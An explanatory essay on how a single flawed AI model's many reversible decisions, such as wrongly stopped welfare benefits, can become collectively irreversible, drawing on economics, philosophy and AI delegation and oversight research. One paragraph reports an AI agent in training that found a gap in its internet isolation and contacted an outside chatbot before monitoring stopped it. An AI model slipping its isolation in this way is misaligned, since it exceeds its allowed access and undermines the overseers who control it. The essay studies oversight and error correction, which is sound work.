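# Why Individually Reversible Decisions Can Be Collectively Irreversible

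## What it means to reverse a decision made by AI

Reversibility is the degree to which people can undo the effects of a decision. Governments and companies now hand many decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), and a common rule is to start with those that are easy to undo. Under this rule, people judge each decision separately. But a single AI model can make millions of decisions, and one flaw in the model can cause the same mistake in many of them. Even if each mistake is easy to undo, undoing all of them may be hard or impossible.

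Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to check whether families still qualify for a monthly benefit. The model misreads one family's income and stops their benefit. The mother phones, and a clerk checks her pay slips and restores the benefit the next day, before any payment is due. The family has lost an hour and had a bad night, but the decision was reversible by almost any standard.

Now suppose the model has done this 60,000 times. A clerk could still restore any one of the benefits in a morning, but it is much less clear whether the agency could restore all of them in time. The agency first has to learn that the other cases exist, many of the families may never phone, and some will have missed rent by the time a clerk reaches the last file.

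### Why reversibility is a test for what to delegate

People who plan the delegation order, meaning the sequence in which kinds of decision go over to AI, usually ask about reversibility together with two other properties: the stakes (how bad a mistake would be) and verifiability (how easily someone can tell that there was a mistake). A little arithmetic shows why the three belong together. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, L the loss if it stands, d the chance that someone notices in time, and r the share of the loss that reversal removes. Then

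expected loss per decision = p × L × (1 − d × r).

If the model is wrong in 2% of cases, a wrong stop costs $1,000, someone catches 90% of wrong stops in time, and reversal recovers 95% of the loss, the expected loss is $2.90 per decision. Without reversal, it would be $20. Easy reversal therefore makes an imperfect model tolerable, but only if someone notices the errors, because a reversible mistake that nobody notices costs as much as an irreversible one. However, planners tend to estimate the detection and recovery rates from single cases, and those estimates may not hold when 60,000 cases go wrong at once.

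The best-known statement of the rule comes from business and predates current AI systems. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive of Amazon, made it in his 2015 letter to shareholders, published in April 2016. He named "one-size-fits-all" decision-making as one trap that causes large companies to lose the ability to invent, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016). He called some decisions one-way doors, because anyone who walks through and dislikes the other side cannot get back, and said companies should make them slowly and after wide consultation. Most decisions, in the passage that Old School Value reprints in *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett’s?*, are two-way doors, which can be reversed. The following year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, concluded that a light process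 is enough for two-way doors: "so what if you're wrong?"

Amazon still uses the rule. In the company's 2024 letter, Andy Jassy, Bezos's successor, described a two-way door as a decision that one can reverse with "few (if any) ramifications", and wrote that people can make such decisions quickly and locally.

This is sensible advice for a manager who makes a modest number of choices and sees how each turns out. It applies less well to the benefit office, where the agency makes the decision but the family lives with the consequences. The agency may therefore not know that it should reverse the decision.

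The rule has since moved from company management into the literature on AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for handing tasks to AI systems and to people. It lists eleven characteristics of a task, including criticality (stakes), verifiability and reversibility, which it defines as the degree to which people can undo the effects of carrying out the task. According to the paper, irreversible tasks, such as executing a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email outside the organisation, call for tighter control and clearer liability than reversible ones, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry.

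A benefit system would very likely stop a family's money by flagging a database entry. The flag takes seconds to remove, but its effects on the family can be much harder to undo, depending on which payment systems, landlords and other offices act on it in the meantime. A planner who considers only the database change will therefore overestimate how reversible the decision is.

Rating each task separately also causes difficulty when there are many tasks. Careful delegation takes time and money, so Tomašev and colleagues allow for a "complexity floor", below which tasks with low criticality, high certainty and short duration can skip the full procedure. This is plainly right for one small task. But if a routine check of one pay slip falls below the floor, so does each of the next million, and nobody applies the procedure to the million as a whole.

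### Stopping, withdrawing authority, undoing and compensating

When an organisation promises that it can "reverse" what an AI system does, it may have any of four different acts in mind.

| Act | What it changes | In the benefit case | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The model's further output | The agency switches the model off | Every benefit already stopped |
| Withdrawing authority | Who makes the next decisions | Clerks take over the income checks | Every benefit already stopped |
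| Undoing | The situation of the people affected | The agency restores the benefit and pays the arrears | Losses that the arrears do not reach |
| Compensating | What those people receive in return for a loss | The agency pays a family for an eviction | The eviction |

Stopping is the act for which engineers have the most exact figures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers the company's safeguards from a model's training to its public release. For research work, the company built a central system that tracks jobs and can halt them. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes that system, reports that a model's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the control system itself fails, and the design works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program.

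The 35 seconds begin with the decision to intervene, though, and reaching that decision can take far longer. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training, working on a task that involved search, found a gap in its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, reported by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to look into it three minutes later, and the job stopped about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated. This was fast by the standards of most organisations, but stopping the job could not recall the questions the agent had already sent.

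Withdrawing authority means taking a kind of work away from the AI system and giving it back to people. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a framework for teams in which people and AI share the work. One of its principles is that delegation must be "reversible", meaning that a team can hand a task back to a person without friction or stigma. The framework has four tiers of autonomy. At the first, AI assists a person who does the work. At the second, AI produces output that a person reviews in full. At the third, people check a sample, starting at 20%. At the fourth, AI works within set bounds, and people handle exceptions and periodic audits.

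In Bara's framework, moving up a tier of delegation is deliberately slow. Bara recommends at least three work cycles before the second tier, five before the third and eight before the fourth, with error rates under a threshold and no critical errors. Moving down is immediate after a critical error, and any team member can trigger it without approval. This asymmetry seems right, since teams under pressure to deliver tend to delegate more. The numbers are Bara's reasoned estimates, and the framework has not been field-tested.

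A demotion changes how future work is handled but doesn't correct work already done. In Bara's illustrative scenario, a six-person software team finds that documentation written by AI needs heavy revision, so it moves documentation down to the first tier for the next two-week cycle. Someone still has to revise the existing documents. Likewise, on the day the benefit agency sent income checks back to its clerks, future families would be safer, but the 60,000 would still be without their money.

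Handing work back also requires people who can still do it. One developer in the scenario has not written a certain kind of test from scratch in three months, so the team schedules a round of that work without AI. An agency that has let its clerks go, or let their skills fade, still has the right to withdraw authority from the AI but cannot exercise it.

When Bara rates a task, the team scores the consequence of an error as low if the error is internal and correctable. A low score makes the task eligible for the highest tier, which has the least human review, if the task is also well structured, easy to verify and one at which the AI has a mature record. If the team judges correctability from one error at a time, a task can reach that tier even though nobody has ever had to correct its errors in bulk.

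Most people who call a decision reversible mean that it can be undone, and the word "reversal" is best kept for that meaning. Reversal means restoring the affected person or system to roughly the state they would have been in without the decision, which can differ from the state they were in before it. Suppose a family receives $600 a month and the agency stops the benefit for three months. Restarting the payments returns the family's file to its earlier state, but without the decision the family would also have had $1,800 more, and perhaps no overdraft charges. Reversal therefore includes paying the arrears and covering the charges. "Roughly" allows for small harms that no agency can undo, such as an hour on the phone or a bad night, but it should not allow for a harm as serious as losing a home.

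Compensation is for losses that can't be reversed. A family paid for an eviction may think the sum fair, but it still lives somewhere else. Arrears can look like compensation because both are paid in money, but arrears return what the decision took away. The distinction matters for the accounts because an agency that pays all 60,000 families a flat sum could report every case as settled while having reversed few of them.

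### How many AI actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often AI agents take actions that can't be undone. It examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' systems running on the company's Claude models. A tool call is a single action by which an AI model does something outside its own text, such as running code, querying a database or sending a message. Claude classified each call from the surrounding context. About 8,000 calls (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

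The 0.8% is good evidence that most single steps by AI agents in late 2025 and early 2026 were of a kind that someone could undo. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their work. The sample also gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file. The share could be quite different in medicine, finance or public administration. The researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand, for privacy reasons, and could not always tell real actions from tests.

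Anthropic acknowledges a different limitation that matters more for the question of 60,000 families. The company had no reliable way to link separate calls into sessions, so it judged each call in isolation and could not reconstruct how actions combine over time. A rate per call can differ greatly from a rate per job. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and they fell at random, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. Real calls do not fall at random, so the true figure could be well below or above 55%, though it would not be 0.8%.

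Linking calls into sessions would still miss the benefit case, because the mistakes are spread across thousands of separate files. Each wrongly stopped benefit is a small change to a record, and a classifier assessing it alone would reasonably mark it reversible. A tally of 60,000 such changes would therefore include no irreversible actions. Yet the same tally would count an email to a single customer as irreversible, even though a second email can often correct it.

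### Classes of decisions and shared errors

The combined effect of such actions is easier to describe for a class of decisions than for a single one. A class is all the decisions made by the same model or rule, whatever their subject or the office that issues them, so one flaw can affect them all. If two agencies rely on the same model, their decisions belong to one class. An agency that uses one model for housing and an unrelated one for child benefit makes decisions in two classes.

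A shared error is a mistake repeated across many decisions because of a common cause. Two systems can make the same number of mistakes even if only one has a shared error. Suppose clerks check the incomes of 6 million families by hand and get 1%, or 60,000, wrong. One clerk misreads a date, another mixes up two families with the same surname, and the mistakes are scattered across many offices and months. Now suppose a model does the checks with the same error rate, but its mistakes come from treating a yearly bonus as monthly pay. Every family affected by that flaw loses its benefit for the same reason, perhaps in the same week.

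Tomašev and colleagues warn of this kind of risk in discussing systemic resilience. They say that too little diversity among the agents that receive the work makes failures more correlated, and that disruptions may cascade. They treat reversibility separately, as a characteristic of a task. Combining the two ideas gives a measure that fits the benefit case, class-level reversibility, which is the share of a class's wrong decisions that people can reverse within a stated time and cost. It can't be calculated from a single case, such as the family whose benefit was restored on Wednesday. If the agency could restore benefits to 3,000 of the 60,000 families within a week and 45,000 within six months, on its existing budget, class-level reversibility would be 5% at one week and 75% at six months.

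## Why "each can be undone" does not mean "all can be undone"

The agency could truthfully tell any one of the 60,000 families that a clerk can restore its benefit within a week. But it has the staff to restore only 3,000 benefits in that time. If it told every family this and they all asked for their benefits back, 57,000 would still be without them after a week.

The mistake is a logical one, and English makes it easy, because "we can reverse any of these decisions" has two meanings. It can mean that for every decision, it is possible to reverse it. It can also mean that it is possible to reverse every decision. Write R(d) for "the agency reverses decision d in time", ∀d for "for every decision d", and ◇ for "it is possible that". Then the two meanings are

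∀d ◇R(d): each decision is reversible.

◇∀d R(d): all the decisions are reversible together.

If an agency can reverse all its decisions together, it can reverse each one, but the converse is not always true. Suppose the Adams and Baker families have both wrongly lost their benefit, each file takes an hour to correct, and the only clerk has one hour left before the monthly payments go out. The clerk can restore either family's benefit in time, but not both.

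Even a bigger test does not show that all the decisions can be undone together. An agency that restores 500 benefits in a drill still does not know whether it can restore 60,000, because that depends on what the reversals use up.

"Possible" has to mean possible with the staff, money and time that the agency has or could realistically get. If it included hiring 10,000 trained clerks overnight, nearly every decision would be reversible and the word would be useless for planning.

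### Ten people and one key

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known example of this gap in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). He asked whether workers under capitalism are forced to sell their labour. Any one worker might escape, for instance by opening a small shop, but there are far fewer such opportunities than workers.

To separate the two facts, Cohen imagined ten people in a room whose only exit is a locked door. A heavy key lies on the floor, and anyone who carries it to the door can get out. But the door will let only one person out before it shuts for good. As it happens, none of the ten tries to leave.

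Each of them is therefore free to leave, because nobody else is trying to get the key, but the ten cannot all leave. Cohen called this collective unfreedom, meaning that a group is not free to do something if it is impossible for all its members to do it. *Are Workers Forced to Work?* (Ehring, 2020) describes Cohen's analysis as distinguishing a distributive sense of "proletariat", in which workers need not be coerced, from a collective sense, in which they are. Cohen could thus agree with both sides of the old dispute over whether workers are forced to work. Philosophers still disagree about whether a group can be unfree in some way that its members are not, but only one person can leave through the door in either case.

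Each person's freedom in the room depends on the other nine staying where they are. Likewise, a family can get its benefit back in a day because few other families are phoning the clerk. An agency's record of quick corrections usually comes from months when few people need a correction, so it is poor evidence of how quickly the agency would make them in a month when 60,000 people do.

But the room's door never opens again, whereas a clerk who finishes one file can start the next. Given enough time, the clerks might get through all 60,000. The stopped benefits are irreversible as a group only if something makes that time too long, and Cohen's example doesn't include anything that would.

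### Liquidity and the bank run

Economists met this problem earlier, when they studied liquidity. An asset is liquid if its owner can turn it into cash quickly and at little loss, so a person who buys one can more or less undo the purchase. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes pointed out that investing in a business had once been largely irrevocable for both the individual and the community. The stock exchange changed this only for the individual. Keynes compared the shareholder to a farmer who checks the barometer after breakfast, takes his capital out of farming between 10 and 11, and considers later in the week whether to put it back.

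The farm stays where it is. A shareholder can sell only if someone else buys, and the country still has the railway or copper mine that the original money built. Keynes concluded that investment is never liquid "for the community as a whole".

The exchange adds to the locked room example because one person gets out by transferring what they hold to someone else. Some administrative corrections work the same way. If a member of parliament gets a family's file moved to the top of the pile, the family gets its money the next day, but every family it overtook waits slightly longer. The clerks still correct the same number of files that week. A report that listed these corrections one by one would make the agency look better at undoing mistakes than it is.

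Keynes also thought that being able to sell an investment easily affects what people do beforehand. It makes the investment reasonably "safe" for the individual, which sometimes encourages investment and sometimes makes the whole system much less stable. I expect something similar in delegation. An agency that regards each automated decision as easy to undo will probably automate more of them, and so increase the number it may one day have to undo together.

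*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) models a bank that lets depositors withdraw at any time but invests their money in projects that pay well only if it doesn't sell them early. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical example. A hundred people deposit $1 each. The bank's investments are worth $100 if it sells them early and $200 if it waits. A quarter of the depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and expects to pay about $1.81 to anyone who waits.

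If 25 people withdraw early, the bank sells $32 of its investments to pay them $1.28 each. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which gives each of the other 75 their $1.81. Every depositor has the right to withdraw early, and the bank can pay any one of them who does. But 79 early withdrawals would cost $101.12, and the bank has only $100, so it can pay any 78 depositors in full but no more.

Depositors who wait begin to lose money well before the 79th withdrawal. If 70 people withdraw early, the bank pays all 70 in full and has $10.40 left, which grows to $20.80, or about 69 cents for each of the 30 who waited. Once more than 56 people withdraw early, those who wait get less than those who don't. A depositor who expects that many withdrawals should therefore withdraw too, even without needing the money, so a run can start from expectations alone. Diamond gives the example of a newspaper story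 about a bank's poor performance. Even people who know the story is wrong may withdraw, because they expect others to believe it.

Diamond and Dybvig also studied how to prevent runs, and their results seriously challenge any claim that collective irreversibility is unavoidable. One remedy is to suspend withdrawals after a fixed number. Depositors who can wait then know their money will still be there, so they have no reason to rush. In the model, this works perfectly if the bank knows how many people will need money early. Otherwise, it may shut out some of them.

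Government deposit insurance works better in the model. The government can tax people to honour its guarantee, so nobody gains by joining a run. Where the number of people with a real need to withdraw is predictable, runs don't happen and the government never has to pay. The two economists wrote in 1983 that institutions dating from the Great Depression had prevented bank runs in the United States since the 1930s. A bank can keep its promise to repay any one depositor but not all of them at once, and adding deposit insurance to the banking system made that promise much safer.

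That remedy only partly carries over to wrong decisions. Insurance stops a run because most people in the queue don't need their money yet and will stay home if it is guaranteed, but the 60,000 families need theirs now. A guarantee of eventual repayment might calm other families who only fear a mistake, and it might persuade some landlords to wait. The agency would still have 60,000 files to correct, and it can raise money faster than it can train people to read pay slips. The remedy carries over best where correction requires only money and the agency can pay a whole group without examining each case.

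### When reversibility does add up

Often, if each change can be undone, all of them can. Suppose a faulty signal from an electricity company switches off the hall light in a thousand homes. Every resident flips the switch back, and all the lights are on again by bedtime. Now suppose the signal instead trips a sealed breaker in each home that only an electrician may reset, and the town has one electrician, who can visit 20 homes a day. The electrician could restore power to any one of the homes today, but restoring it to all thousand will take 50 working days.

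Let tᵢ be the time it takes to put home i right. The residents, who all work at once, finish after

max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ),

while the electrician finishes after

t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ.

Adding another ordinary home hardly changes the maximum, but it always lengthens the sum.

Four conditions, taken together, are enough for individual reversibility to add up:

- Each undo is independent of the others, so that carrying out one does not block or spoil another.
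- The undos draw on no shared resource, such as staff, money or spare parts.
- There is no deadline.
- Nobody has acted on the result in the meantime.

The light switches meet all four conditions. Independence is the easiest to overlook, because it can fail even when staff and money are plentiful. Suppose a hospital's software wrongly stops two drugs that lower a patient's blood pressure. Some weeks later, a doctor might safely restart either drug alone, but restarting both at full dose on the same day could make the patient faint. The last condition fails if a landlord has already acted on the wrong decision by letting the family's flat to someone else, because the agency's correction does not bind the new tenant.

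The conditions are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary. Sharing an electrician is no trouble when the fault affects 20 homes. A shortage of electricians also does little harm if the breaker feeds only a hall light, since people can live with a dark hall for ten weeks. If it feeds the heating in January, pipes will burst in some of the homes near the end of the list, and resetting the breaker won't mend them. Scarcity usually matters because delay does harm. The exceptions are resources that a reversal uses up and waiting doesn't restore, such as the one opening of Cohen's door or the bank's $100.

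Much of what AI systems do is probably like the light switch. If a coding assistant makes the same bad edit in a thousand separate projects, each programmer can restore an earlier version on their own machine, provided nobody has released the code yet.

### The argument in numbered premises

The case against judging decisions one at a time can now be set out in full.

1. Each decision in the class is reversible on its own.
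2. A shared error can make many of these decisions need reversal together.
3. Reversals draw on limited shared resources.
4. Cases become harder to repair while they wait.

Therefore, beyond some number of wrong decisions, it is impossible to repair all of them in time.

Suppose every reversal takes at least k hours of skilled work, and people can put in at most H such hours before the cases are past repair. They can then complete at most H/k reversals, and an error that affects more cases than that will leave some people without a remedy. This conclusion follows whether or not each decision is reversible on its own. The argument includes individual reversibility as a premise because that is what planners check, and because the conclusion would be obvious if each decision were irreversible.

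This proves only that a limit exists. The limit might be 3,000 or 10 million, and whether a flaw in a real model could exceed it depends on the model and the organisation that uses it.

The premise that errors are shared matters more than it may seem to, because an average error rate does not show it. If the clerks check 6 million files a year and make about 60,000 independent mistakes, chance alone would rarely move the yearly total by more than 500. An agency that can correct 100,000 mistakes a year in time would correct all of them. A model that makes no mistakes in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth has a flaw that affects 600,000 families, also averages 60,000 mistakes a year. In the bad year, however, the agency can correct only 100,000 in time and leaves 500,000 uncorrected, an average of 50,000 a year over the decade.

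Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises or show that the limit is too high to matter, and each premise has its critics. One can object that many of the decisions were never reversible, since even a single family that goes three days without money for food is harmed in a way that back payment does not undo. A careful organisation can reply to the premise that a shared error makes many decisions need reversal together by saying that it introduces models gradually and will catch a flaw while the number of cases is small. The capacity to reverse decisions may not be scarce either, because errors with one cause may have one cure, and a computer could then reverse them all with a single rule. Critics can also dispute the premise that waiting makes repair harder, since many wrongs can be repaired almost as well later. A refund of $40 with interest, for example, is about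 as good in March as in January.

I think the objection about a single cure is the most dangerous to the argument, because both start from the fact that the mistakes have a common cause. That cause makes the mistakes numerous, but it may also make them similar enough for one cure to fix them all. If the objection about food money succeeds, however, the situation is worse than the argument claims, because some of the harm was irreversible from the start.

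### Reversibility as a matter of degree

Since the limit depends on time and money, calling a class of decisions simply "reversible" or "irreversible" leaves out most of what a planner needs to know. Class-level reversibility is a share. If N is the number of wrong decisions in the class, and n(T, B) is the number that people can reverse within time T and budget B, then

class-level reversibility = n(T, B) / N.

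For the thousand homes with tripped breakers, the share that can be undone is 2% after one day, 10% after a five-day week and 100% after ten weeks, provided that nothing gets worse in the meantime. If the fault had affected only 20 homes, the share would be 100% after one day. A measure of reversibility therefore has to include the size of the error as well as the time and the budget. People usually judge reversibility one case at a time, which amounts to assuming that N = 1.

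More time or money never lowers the share if people use it well, but sometimes no amount of either will raise the share to 100%. If pipes burst in 50 of the thousand homes before the electrician could have reached them, resetting breakers can restore at most 95% of the homes, however large the budget.

The choice of T partly determines whose interests count. An agency may consider six months a reasonable time to restore 60,000 benefits. A family whose rent is due on Friday has a shorter repair window (the period in which a wrong decision can still be put right), and a correction in month five mostly just pays them arrears. When windows differ this much, it would be better to count the share of cases that people can reverse within each case's own window, though few organisations are likely to know what those windows are.

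The choice of N is also open to abuse. N should include every wrong decision, whether or not anyone has complained. An agency that receives 4,000 complaints and resolves all of them can claim a perfect record, but if 60,000 families wrongly lost their benefit, it has reversed less than 7% of its mistakes.

Calling a class "collectively irreversible" then means that the share is unacceptably low within the time that matters. This is partly a judgement, and people can reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

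### Small decisions and small risks

Two older arguments also warn against judging actions one at a time, and they are easy to confuse with this one. One comes from the economist Alfred Kahn's 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions." In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), Kahn imagines a hundred consumers who each choose an option x, and whose choices together cause the market to make a large decision X. The same hundred people might have voted against X if anyone had asked them. Kahn objected that consumers in a market decide only narrow questions, and can end up worse off as a result.

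Kahn's own example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, the only way in and out of town that worked in all weather. In good weather, travellers often preferred to drive, fly or take the bus, and eventually the railway withdrew its passenger trains because they earned too little to cover their costs. Kahn reckoned he would have pledged more each year to keep the trains than he had been spending on tickets, but nobody had offered him that choice.

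Each traveller in Ithaca chose sensibly in going by car, and the loss was a separate event, the closure, which none of them had decided on. In the benefit case, one model made all 60,000 decisions, every one of them is wrong, and the loss consists of those same decisions left uncorrected. The remedy for Kahn's problem is to ask people the large question before their small choices settle it. An agency with a shared error already wants to give the money back but lacks the means to do so in time.

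The other neighbour is the risk that builds up when people or machines do something slightly dangerous very often. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, put this into a formula. If each of N actions has an independent chance p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If 10,000 independent actions each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. Organisations can mistake a low error rate per action for a low overall risk.

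That is correct and important, but it concerns actions that may each be irreversible on their own. If each action is fully reversible on its own, then p = 0 and the formula gives a risk of zero for any number of actions, which leaves out the 60,000 families. Counting each wrongly stopped benefit as a contribution to a collective loss does not solve this, because the chance that one decision contributes depends on how many others have gone wrong. The actions are then no longer independent, so the formula does not apply.

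Shared errors also make losses less likely but much larger when they occur. In the example of 10,000 independent actions, the expected number of losses is one, and more than five would occur less than once in a thousand runs. If a single flaw instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining all 10,000 actions, the expected number of losses is still one. The chance of any loss falls from 63% to 0.01%, but a loss would then mean 10,000 losses at once. An organisation that prepares for a few failures at a time will be badly prepared for that.

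The difference affects which safeguards will work. Shu and Wei define irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, such as the use of force or the shutdown of critical infrastructure, and propose that AI systems should have no authority to carry them out. This rule would prevent many disasters. But if officials apply it to decisions one at a time, it allows the benefit checks, because a clerk can restore one family's benefit in a morning.

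Shu and Wei also describe a process that could bring all these problems together. Once an organisation relies on an AI system, it cuts staff, lets its procedures for exceptional cases decay and builds other tools around the system's output. Each step is small and looks reasonable at the time, like a trip by car from Ithaca. Going back gets harder, even if the organisation meant to delegate only provisionally. Their account is theoretical, and they say it needs testing sector by sector. If it is right, an organisation may be able to repair fewer wrong decisions in time, just as the number it could get wrong is growing.

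## How wrong decisions pile up before anyone notices

A flawed model goes on making wrong decisions until someone stops it. Let v be the number of decisions it makes per day, e the share that the flaw makes wrong, and D the detection delay in days, which runs from the first wrong decision until the responsible body accepts that there is a flaw and stops it. Then

wrong decisions at detection = v × e × D.

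Suppose the benefit agency's model makes 20,000 decisions a day. It treats yearly bonuses as monthly pay, which makes 2% of its decisions wrong, or 400 a day. The agency finds and fixes the flaw after 150 days. By then the model has wrongly stopped 400 × 150 = 60,000 benefits.

Halving any one of these quantities halves the total. The agency can read the volume from its own records and estimate the error rate by testing the model before launch, but it can only guess at the delay, which varies widely. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged a misbehaving agent within 15 minutes, while a British ministry took more than ten years to correct faulty guidance on benefits for carers.

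A delay of 150 days can build up without anyone being especially careless. The first families might miss a payment after 30 days, and the first complaints might come 20 days later. For the next 85 days, clerks might treat each complaint as an isolated mistake. Managers might then argue for two weeks about whether the model is at fault and take one more day to switch it off, so a faster off switch would save at most a day.

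### A trickle of appeals, then a surge

Suppose one wronged family in a hundred appeals. If clerks had made the 400 daily mistakes independently, the agency would receive four appeals a day about them, which it could easily handle for years. The flawed model also produces four appeals a day at first. Different officials grant them and close the files. Nobody has a reason to connect the appeals, especially if they arrive among dozens about other things.

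The two cases differ once someone sees the cause. An agency that finds a clerk misread one date learns almost nothing about other files. But if it finds that the model misreads bonuses, it knows to search for every family with a bonus, and it finds about 60,000 files that need correcting. (This ignores the few hundred families who have already won their appeals, who make little difference to the total.) At four appeals a day, the same number of cases would have taken 41 years to arrive.

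The shared error is better in one respect, because it lets the agency find the families who never appeal. With independent mistakes, the agency would have to recheck every file to find those families, who make up 99 in every hundred, so they would probably never get their money back. The surge is large partly because the agency can find them.

Appeals can also go on for years without revealing the cause to anyone who will act on it. *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) examines a British benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone with a disability. The Department for Work and Pensions told many of them to repay money because they had earned too much. Carers could appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, but its rulings apply only to the case before it. Rulings of the Upper Tribunal bind the department in all similar cases. Sometimes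 the department lost at the lower tribunal and chose not to challenge the ruling, because the Upper Tribunal might have rejected its approach altogether. The carer who had appealed no longer owed the money, but the department could go on treating everyone else as before.

### The best case for small decisions

In "Low-stakes alignment" (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the most careful argument that small decisions are safe. He was defining a research problem and did not claim that real systems always meet its conditions.

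A situation is low-stakes, in this sense, if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. A situation is not low-stakes if the system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

If the stakes are low, developers don't have to foresee every tricky case. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but its developers can train it on the decisions that arise. It then improves before the mistakes add up to much.

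The formal version concerns a system that makes T decisions in turn, and uses two quantities:

- ρ (rho) is a limit on how much worse one choice can be than another in any single decision, assuming that the system behaves well ever after.
- k, the latency, is how many decisions pass before developers can put a system trained on the data so far to work.

The target is for the system to achieve a total value within

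O(ρk√T)

of what an aligned system, meaning one that does what people want, would achieve. The O means "at most some constant times". Dividing by T gives an average shortfall per decision of at most a constant times ρk/√T, so running the system four times as long halves the limit on the average.

Christiano argues for this target in two steps. He first shows that the total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls from single decisions. He starts with an imagined run in which every choice is the aligned one, then swaps in the system's actual choices one by one, from first to last. Each swap adds exactly that decision's shortfall to the total, and after T swaps the imagined run has become the real one. The second step uses a standard result about systems that keep learning as they act. If the measure of error is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that small improvements always lead towards the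 best answer), the sum grows only in proportion to √T. Neural networks don't meet this condition, but Christiano gives informal reasons to expect a similar result and acknowledges that this is hard to prove.

The limit is useful only if ρk, the most damage the system can do before retraining takes effect, is small compared with the total value at stake. Suppose a wrongly stopped benefit costs a family $1,000. If the agency learned the right answer to each case the same day and retrained its model every night, k would be 20,000 decisions and ρk would be $20 million. If learning the answers and retraining took 150 days, k would be 3 million and ρk would be $3 billion. These figures assume that every decision is as bad as possible. If 2% were wrong, the actual damage after 150 days would be $60 million.

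The latency is therefore related to the pile-up formula. If retraining has to wait until the agency detects the flaw, then k = v × D, and the number of wrong decisions is e × k.

It is also easy to underestimate ρ, which has to cover the worst situation the system could meet. Suppose a wrong stop causes a $1,000 loss, and a clerk can recover 95% of it by restoring the benefit the next morning. A planner who tests single cases might then put the cost of a wrong stop at $50. But if thousands of families are already waiting for a clerk, the same decision could cost nearly the full $1,000.

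Christiano's argument also depends heavily on someone being able to tell good decisions from bad ones. The derivation starts by assuming that developers can calculate the value of each choice exactly. Christiano grants that nobody can, since the best choice may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years, and so aims for something weaker in practice. The benefit agency's main difficulty is recognizing bad decisions. If it believes that the model's decisions are right, it can retrain on them every night and the flaw will survive. Retraining is fast, but the latency that matters is still the 150 days people take to find out that bonuses are the problem.

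Christiano also concedes that even if every decision is low-stakes and safeguards make any large change slow, things can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. In the benefit case, any clerk could understand a misread bonus, but the damage still builds up because nobody looks at enough of the files together.

Christiano's conclusion is conditional, so none of this refutes it. An agency with fast and accurate feedback could safely let a model make many small decisions. Whether it has such feedback depends on what causes the delay.

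### Whether more decisions make it worse

Under the pile-up formula, a busier model does more damage if the delay stays the same, but higher volume can also shorten the delay.

Suppose the agency has people check a random 1% of decisions, and they recognise the flaw after 3,000 checks, about 60 of which reveal a misread bonus. If the model makes 20,000 decisions a day, they check 200 a day and find the flaw in 15 days. By then the model has made 300,000 decisions, 6,000 of them wrong. If it makes 200,000 decisions a day, they check 2,000 a day and find the flaw in a day and a half, again after 6,000 wrong decisions.

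In general, if s is the share of decisions that people check and m is the number of checks they need, the delay is m/(s × v) days. Putting this into the formula gives

v × e × m/(s × v) = e × m/s,

and the volume cancels out. Call this a sampling delay. A fixed delay, by contrast, depends on the calendar. It can arise because a decision takes months to show its effects, or because officials ignore warnings until an inquiry forces them to act.

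| Decisions per day | Sampling delay | Wrong decisions | Fixed delay | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 150 days | 6,000 | 150 days | 6,000 |
| 20,000 | 15 days | 6,000 | 150 days | 60,000 |
| 200,000 | 1.5 days | 6,000 | 150 days | 600,000 |

When the delay comes from sampling, the error rate may hardly affect how many wrong decisions pile up. If checkers see 1% of decisions and need to find 60 misread bonuses before they recognise the pattern, a rarer flaw takes proportionately longer to find, and the model makes 60/0.01 = 6,000 wrong decisions whatever the error rate. But 60 similar mistakes are easier to spot among 3,000 files than among 300,000, so a rare flaw will probably lead to somewhat more than 6,000.

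This is a real objection to the claim that high volume is dangerous in itself, but it depends on the agency checking a fixed share of decisions. If the agency has only enough staff for 200 checks a day, a tenfold rise in volume leaves the delay at 15 days and raises the number of wrong decisions from 6,000 to 60,000. An AI checker could keep pace with the volume, but if it misunderstood bonuses in the same way as the model, it would pass every file.

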